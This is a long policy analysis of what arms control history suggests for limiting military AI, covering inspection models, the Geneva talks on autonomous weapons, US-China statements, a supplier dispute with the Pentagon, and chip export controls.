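Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages of nuclear weapons and decided against them. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect allies that went without them. Exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment, and states that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. Over time, most governments also came to believe that respectable countries do not acquire nuclear weapons.

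The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did several countries with active weapons programmes. India's nuclear test in 1974 led exporters to agree on a list of items they would sell only under inspection. When inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider access, and 140 states have since accepted it. Robichaud concludes that weak early rules on AI would be no reason for despair. But inspectors had three decades to improve the nuclear system, and in that time producing the material, the hard part of making a bomb, stayed slow and expensive.

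The forecasts also make the treaty look more effective than it was. Analysts in the early 1960s assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so, because the three existing nuclear powers had. If that assumption was wrong, many of the countries they expected to build the bomb would not have done so even without the treaty.

The important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is what countries get in return for abstaining. American allies that gave up nuclear weapons still had American protection, but a country that gives up advanced chips gets no comparable substitute unless others share the benefits of AI or promise to defend it.

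The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, but it failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from catching up. By this reasoning, China would probably reject a cap on AI that left the United States ahead, but it might agree to keep dangerous models from third parties.

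The bargain behind the treaty is now under strain. On 22 May 2026, its members ended their third regular review conference in a row without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet, said a very important reason for the failure was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

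Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) draws the narrower lesson that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also sank the 2015 and 2022 meetings. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and no country acquired a bomb because of the deadlock. But the deadlock warns that members may be unwilling to strengthen the rules, and that willingness would matter a great deal for an AI agreement that needs frequent updating.

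### Why inspections can make a state less safe

States could save enormous sums by agreeing to limit their arms, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states may avoid these agreements because inspectors could learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also reveal how to attack the base. A common explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

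In their mathematical model, state A monitors state B, which may try to arm in secret. An attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. *G* is what B gains by obtaining the weapon, compared with what it gets if A catches and punishes it. *S* is the value that an agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and it is also the most that A can offer B for complying. If later payoffs count as much as immediate ones, B complies when

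(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the new weapon appears or because A detects a failed attempt.

In an invented example where *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.5 and *S* is 3, the temptation is 1.5, and A has to detect at least 38 percent of failed attempts to keep B from cheating. If the weapon is worth 15 instead of 10, A has to detect at least 79 percent. Weapons that would change the balance of power more therefore need closer monitoring.

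If spies and satellites can provide the required level of detection, the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise B has to open its territory. The more it opens, the more A learns about B's other forces, and beyond some point A would rather use that knowledge to attack or outbuild B than keep the agreement. If that point comes when A can detect 60 percent of failed attempts, an agreement is possible for the less valuable weapon but not for the more valuable one. The model implies that without this danger, states could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

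### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries that differ in period, weapons and the states involved. In one of them, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also handled his personal security. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide.

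Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could check on one another without inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because the same factories could make civilian and military planes. France wanted inspections, but the British Admiralty feared they would expose its depleted stocks of war material.

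In the first round of US-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, it asked for access to only one Soviet production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

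This history shows that governments worried about what inspectors would see. It is harder to show that the worry decided the outcome, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and the inspection plan improved at the same time as relations did. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

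The model implies that a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch can last only if neither side is tempted to break it, because no nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command system. Its main value may be to reassure rivals who are unsure what a government wants.

### Telling military technology from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why inspections are more dangerous for some technologies than for others. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so that fact alone explains little. Vaynman and Volpe focus on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian one, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

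If the military and civilian forms of a technology look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is also in use everywhere, they will see much that is unrelated to the agreement. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

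The dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. To judge distinguishability, researchers compared the physical features of the civilian and military forms, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. For integration, they looked at the range of uses and at the cost of each additional unit. They then gave each technology a high or low score on both properties. Some scores changed over time, which makes 29 episodes in all:

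| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles from 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 episodes, such as warships and artillery. States often reached agreements but avoided or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. Some agreements, several with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons and recent drones. Almost no agreements. |

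Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". Its one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical ones. The biological convention has no inspectors. Vaccine and weapons laboratories can use the same equipment, and biotechnology has spread through medicine and farming.

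Chemical plants are also common, and it is hard to tell military ones from civilian ones. But armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspections put few other military secrets at risk. The chemical industry still pressed for limits on inspectors to protect its trade secrets.

CNAS rates both conventions "generally successful, with some exceptions". For the Biological Weapons Convention, the exceptions include the Soviet Union, which ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Inspectors would not necessarily have found the programme, but it was easier to hide without them. An unverified ban can discourage governments that care about its purpose, but it offers little protection against one that decides to cheat.

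German disarmament after the First World War shows how much access inspectors need when civilian and military production overlap. The Allies had to monitor about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both kinds of goods. Vaynman and Volpe report that one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway development. British officials still thought the inspections worked, according to Coe and Vaynman. Germany accepted the inspections because it had lost the war, so they are a poor model for an agreement between equals.

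Researchers have offered different explanations for why the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles in 1964 but limited missile launchers in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the missiles. Early ones used launch pads much like those for space rockets, while later ones stood in underground silos that nobody could mistake for a space centre. Satellites and missiles both changed within a few years, so these two cases cannot show which change mattered more.

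### Where military AI and computing clusters belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. The difference between a civilian and a military system may lie in code that outsiders cannot see, and both armies and companies are adopting AI for many purposes. They suggest that states concentrate on managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. This supports rules on use, but under such rules other states can respond only after a violation has done its damage.

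Some military uses are easier to place than others. Software that ranks targets has no visible military form, but a drone does. States could limit a drone's size or payload, as CNAS proposes, to avoid judging its software. That would move the limit towards the warship cell, but it would also restrict drones that a person controls.

The dataset leaves out chips and computers because they are not weapons. In a quick assessment in their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used, with military and civilian versions that are hard to tell apart, which would put them in the dead zone too. They warn against counting this as evidence, since states had little reason to limit such products in the past and gained from competing over them.

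If an agreement bans only training AI for military use, inspectors have to find out what each large computing cluster is used for, which they cannot tell by looking at the building. Under a limit on all large training runs, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would need to know only how much computing takes place. Such a limit would somewhat resemble the naval treaties, which set maximum sizes for ships that were large, expensive and slow to build.

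A universal cap would make violations easier to detect, but inspectors at a data centre could still come across commercial secrets or military work unrelated to the agreement. It would also burden civilian companies much more than the naval treaties did, since those treaties did not limit merchant ships.

### When the balance of power changes

Several Cold War treaties ended after working for decades. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences, citing missiles from North Korea and Iran, neither of which was a party to it. The INF Treaty lasted from 1987 to 2019. Russia broke it by testing banned missiles, but both Russia and the United States had also complained that it left China free to build them. In 2007, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

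New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2022 CNAS classed it as a success but warned that China's nuclear build-up could complicate further reductions. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 at the end of its fixed term. This was not a breach, but it leaves the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed limit.

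Lamberth and Scharre conclude that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to join. This favours limits on the most advanced AI, which few countries can develop, over limits on drones, which dozens can build. The advantage may be temporary, because a limit that only the United States and China accept would come under the same pressure as the INF Treaty once a third country could train comparable models.

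### Why the successes may mislead

The high success rates in the CNAS table partly reflect what states chose to ban. The successful bans cover weapons on the moon, military bases in Antarctica and bullets that leave glass in the body, none of which an army badly needed. CNAS acknowledges that many successful limits apply to weapons that are not particularly effective. A government that signs such a treaty may behave as it would have without one.

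The entries are also far from independent. Poison and gas appear in several of them, so one old taboo counts more than once. The table also includes Japan's restrictions on firearms, which lasted about 250 years, but the shogun imposed them on his own subjects and did not need to persuade a rival. With so few separate cases, the table cannot show how much a clear line or a small number of parties contributes on its own, especially since Cold War treaties often had several advantages at once.

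Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers already know which limits survived when they judge how valuable a weapon was or how clear a rule was. A weapon that armies gave up easily looks less valuable afterwards. Vaynman and Volpe reduce one source of bias by including technologies on which states never reached agreement. Their scores still depend on judgement, and one cell of their table is based on only two episodes.

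Armed forces want AI far more than they wanted blinding lasers. In that respect, its closest precedents are aircraft and submarines, which were also new, useful and built on civilian technology. States kept both weapons, promised to use them with restraint, and broke those promises in war.

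## The rules on military uses that exist so far

No treaty yet specifically regulates military AI. Governments have accepted nonbinding principles and declarations, and a few have written rules for their own forces. Supporters of regulating uses say that limits on use are the ones rivals can agree on, so it matters which wording governments have accepted and which they have refused.

### The expert talks in Geneva

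The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members assigned the subject of autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to any member. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but none of the principles forbids any weapon.

The drafts that the experts discussed in 2025 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the law of war, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. For all other autonomous weapons, the drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An army could provide this by limiting a weapon's targets, operating time and area, and by testing it and training its users.

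The prohibition adds little, since the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The requirements would add more, because the general duties of distinction and precaution do not specify how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. The drafts did not include the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, a disarmament commentator who favours a treaty, calls the experts' report heavily watered down and blames Russia and the United States.

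### How the review conference lost the word "negotiate"

The convention's consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the talks because they know the others cannot outvote them. But it also lets any one of the 128 members block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

A majority of the governments at the conference wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen would have accepted a deadline of one year. Løvold's account shows how the proposal shrank:

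| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol and later without that presumption |
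| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Even the 2:00 version left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title refers to "prohibitions or restrictions". In a video message that week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

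The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Jurist reports that they will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members must again decide by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each still block a protocol.

The new mandate differs little from the previous one. Since 2023 the experts had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its legal nature. They may now draft the instrument itself, but its legal nature is still undecided. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

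### What each side wanted

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any negotiations, which some delegates suspected was a bargaining tactic. Løvold holds both countries responsible for the weak agreement, although his account of the last night describes mainly Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

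Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a treaty. They argued that existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. None of the seven is among the leading military powers.

The size of their support depends on how one counts. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a figure from the middle of the conference, but Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiations. A government that is open to negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty. The campaign's worldwide count is 130 countries.

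China has taken a position between these camps. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. In a 2022 working paper it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its listed features of an unacceptable weapon include that no human can intervene at any point, that nobody can stop it once it has started, and that it keeps learning and may develop beyond what its users expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all these features, China could sign such a treaty without giving up any system its forces are likely to want, because an army would have little reason to build a weapon it can never stop.

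### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so Russia cannot block a resolution there. In October 2026 the Assembly supported action on autonomous weapons by a wide margin, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But its resolutions are recommendations, and a government can vote for one without changing anything in its armed forces. At least 65 of the 163 were not among the 98 states that the campaign counted in Geneva a few weeks later. Some of those missing states do not belong to the weapons convention, so the gap does not measure how many changed their minds.

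The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but voted against the 2025 resolution, as did Russia. China abstained in 2023.

A separate 2025 resolution dealt with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It passed with more than 100 votes in favour, but around 40 states abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The vote suggests that the nuclear consensus is limited. The United States had already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution also covered the systems that inform a leader and transmit the order. Governments that accept human control over the decision may still want AI in those systems, or may not want the Assembly to tell them how to run their nuclear forces.

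The majority could also leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as campaigners and sympathetic governments did with landmines. Løvold thinks that states serious about the subject will now have to do so. They would get clearer rules, probably sooner. Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out, so the treaty would at first bind mostly states that do not lead in these weapons.

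### What American and Chinese leaders have said

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, focusing on its military applications. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

The main result came six months later. After Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

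The Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, not the steps leading up to it. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in a 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Under that wording, unlike the Biden–Xi one, a government would have to ask whether people still control the warning systems.

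In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the US and China announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which Donald Trump prefers to the term "artificial intelligence" and which both leaders agreed to use, so it does not mean only hypothetical systems that could outdo humans at everything.

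The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That would probably include an AI system that breaks into a defence network, but perhaps not one that misidentifies a target at sea. The two sides might discuss the misidentified target through the separate military crisis communications instead.

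Both governments confirmed these steps, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

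Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In the same sentence he said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

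The first version covers every military decision, including the choice of a single target, while the last covers only the start of a major operation. A small raid by autonomous drones would break the first and might fall outside the last. All three require a human to be "involved" but not to make the decision, and Bessent did not explain what "involved" means. He also mentioned other safeguards without describing them.

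The Chinese accounts do not contain the pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His proposal is about AI in general. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by Yang and Wang (2026), has the same sentence and adds that Trump named super intelligence as a field for more cooperation. It lists one agreement between the two sides, an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

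China may still have agreed to what Bessent described. Its defence ministry has said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, so the pledge would fit its public position. But only the US has announced the pledge, and it did so in an interview, so China could easily say later that it meant something else. An agreed text could go in the action plan, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

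The statements have become broader and less exact over time. In 2024 the two countries agreed on one sentence about one decision. By November 2026 the subject was all military decisions, or all major ones, and no wording had been published to check.

### The American declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review new systems for compliance with the law of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life cycle and train the people who use them. States should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

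The first version also included a promise of human control over actions "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The version that other countries joined in November 2023 left it out. Although the declaration was not legally binding, removing this promise made it easier for countries to join.

The declaration was announced at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. The summits produce their own documents, which are also voluntary:

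| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | No | No |

The document from A Coruña in Spain affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed it. The commitments are modest, but most countries at the summit declined to sign. Several participants told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign anything.

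Advocates of voluntary norms argue that states will accept them more readily than a treaty. The record of the summits supports this only for 2023. By 2026, neither of the two leading AI powers still supported the same kind of document, which suggests that relations between governments matter at least as much as legal form.

### The American directive and Congress

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the most detailed rule that any major military power has published for itself. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target, so a commander who understands a weapon and chooses when and where to release it may have exercised enough judgement.

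The directive works mainly through procedure. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces field it. They check, for instance, whether testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the limits its commander set. Some systems need no review, including supervised guns that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

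A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or other countries, so Congress has begun to put parts of the policy into law. The defence act for the 2025 financial year states that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. It also requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

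In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would go further. It would forbid the department to launch a nuclear weapon with AI, kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, or use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill would turn a standard of "appropriate" judgement into a prohibition that a court could apply. Because it would bind only American forces, it could take effect sooner than an international agreement, but it would not restrict China or Russia.

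### The British plan for a "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

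None of these themes is specific to armed forces. One advantage of the G20 is that the United States, China and Russia are all members. But Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios has rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". A compact with American support would probably have to be voluntary and leave military uses to other talks.

### Limits that suppliers set

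A company that sells AI to an army can set rules for its use in the contract, without a treaty. In early 2026, a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how strong such rules are.

The Pentagon was using Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic allowed most military work, including intelligence analysis and planning, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use. Officials said they had no plans for either excluded use but argued that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law.

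Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop both exclusions, and Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on American systems.

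Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, which it said respected similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. However, the weapons clause it published applies where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. If the department changed Directive 3000.09, the limit in the contract would change with it. Anthropic's exclusion did not depend on the customer's policy, which was a large part of why the Pentagon disliked it.

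Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned the government's power to punish a supplier and did not establish that a supplier may control how an army fights.

The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse, and that it can lose a government's business by doing so. It is much weaker evidence that refusing changes what an army does. The Pentagon had a replacement within a day, and news organisations reported that US forces kept using Claude in the war against Iran during the months allowed for the change. A supplier has more influence if no competitor offers a comparable model or if all competitors insist on the same limit, but neither was true in this case.

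Companies can also easily withdraw limits of this kind. Google's published principles included a promise not to develop AI for weapons until the company removed it in February 2025. Companies can do little to enforce limits on open-weight models. Meta's terms for Llama excluded military use, with later exceptions for the United States and some allies, but Russian developers adapted the model anyway.

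### What armed forces do differently

Of the existing rules, the American directive is the most likely to have changed what an army does. It gives named officials the power to stop a weapon, and engineers who expect a review have a reason to build in limits and keep test records. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the department does not publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed, changed or rejected, and because an army has its own reasons to avoid weapons that might attack its soldiers.

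The nuclear statements describe what governments say they already do. They may make it harder for a later leader to automate a launch, since an official who objects can point to a public promise. No government is known to have removed a system from its nuclear forces because of these statements.

Russia and Ukraine are the harder test for the Geneva talks because both belong to the weapons convention and need drones that work under jamming. Russia has probably fielded a drone that chooses its own targets, despite twelve years of discussion. In the Ukrainian systems that CSIS examined, a person still decided whether to attack, although no treaty on autonomous weapons required it. Ukrainian commanders may keep that decision with a person because they respect the law of war, because they distrust the software, or both. If distrust is the main reason, they could hand the decision to the software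 once it improves.

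## Whether AI capabilities can be kept from spreading

Capability controls can work only if outsiders cannot get some essential input to AI without permission. American export controls have kept China short of advanced chips since 2022, but freely available models have still nearly matched the best ones within about a year. Models spread much more easily than chips because copying a file of weights takes minutes, while building a chip factory takes years and billions of dollars. The drones and targeting software that armies already use also need few advanced chips.

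### Machines and chips

The machines that make advanced chips are the hardest input to AI to get. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. Each one is about the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it, so smuggling one is hardly practical. Older machines, spare parts and experienced engineers' knowledge cross borders more easily.

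Chinese factories therefore make AI chips with older equipment. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is stuck with 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Huawei plans to fit more circuits on a chip by stacking them vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind will not arrive until 2030.

Only a few companies can manufacture advanced processors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, as well as three suppliers of chip design software. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all of this memory, and a shortage of it is currently the main limit on Huawei's production.

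Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte in 2026, and will get nine times as much in 2028. These estimates imply that Huawei's output of computing power is about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and will be about 1 percent in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

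Finished chips are easier to smuggle than the machines that make them because they are small, valuable and easy to resell. Smugglers typically buy them through companies in third countries that conceal the real customer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That would buy roughly 97,000 Nvidia H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. Some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China. Both figures are uncertain because the first is inferred from trade statistics and the second covers all of Megaspeed's deals, including any chips that were not diverted.

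### Weights, algorithms and people

Most advanced models belong to companies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that wants to control weights therefore has to work through companies, some of which win customers by giving the weights away.

Thieves or disloyal employees can steal a model's weights. Outsiders can also imitate a model without its weights by training their own model on its answers. The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to publish it. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, because training needs scarce chips, but can do almost nothing about a model once it has been released.

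No one has exclusive control over algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the technical innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. However, the benefits of some of the most valuable ideas appear only in large training runs, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. Developers with too few chips will find it harder to tell which ideas work at scale, so chip controls also slow research somewhat.

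Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models. A government could identify many of them, but they change employers and countries and take their knowledge with them. Their scarcity will also limit the spread of capabilities less as AI systems do more of the research. If a model could replace a good researcher, anyone who copied its weights could run as many copies as their chips allowed, which would give them the equivalent of a research staff.

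### The American chip rules

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. For some buyers it applies a presumption of denial, which means that it refuses nearly every application. For others it decides case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, but one that has moved "in fits and starts":

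| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are located | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide licensing for chips and for some model weights | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | A new administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
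| January 2026 | China may apply for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips without a presumption of denial | Looser |
| November 2026 | Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and shipping chips to five more countries require licences; the entry for model weights disappears | Tighter on chips, looser on weights |

Under the January 2026 decision, exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Even with these conditions, licensed sales could outweigh smuggling. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at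 least 2028 or 2029. Three million is a hypothetical figure, not a count of actual sales, but it is about thirty times the number of chips that could have been bought through the suspected Malaysian trade. China could also keep using the chips it had already bought if the rules were later tightened.

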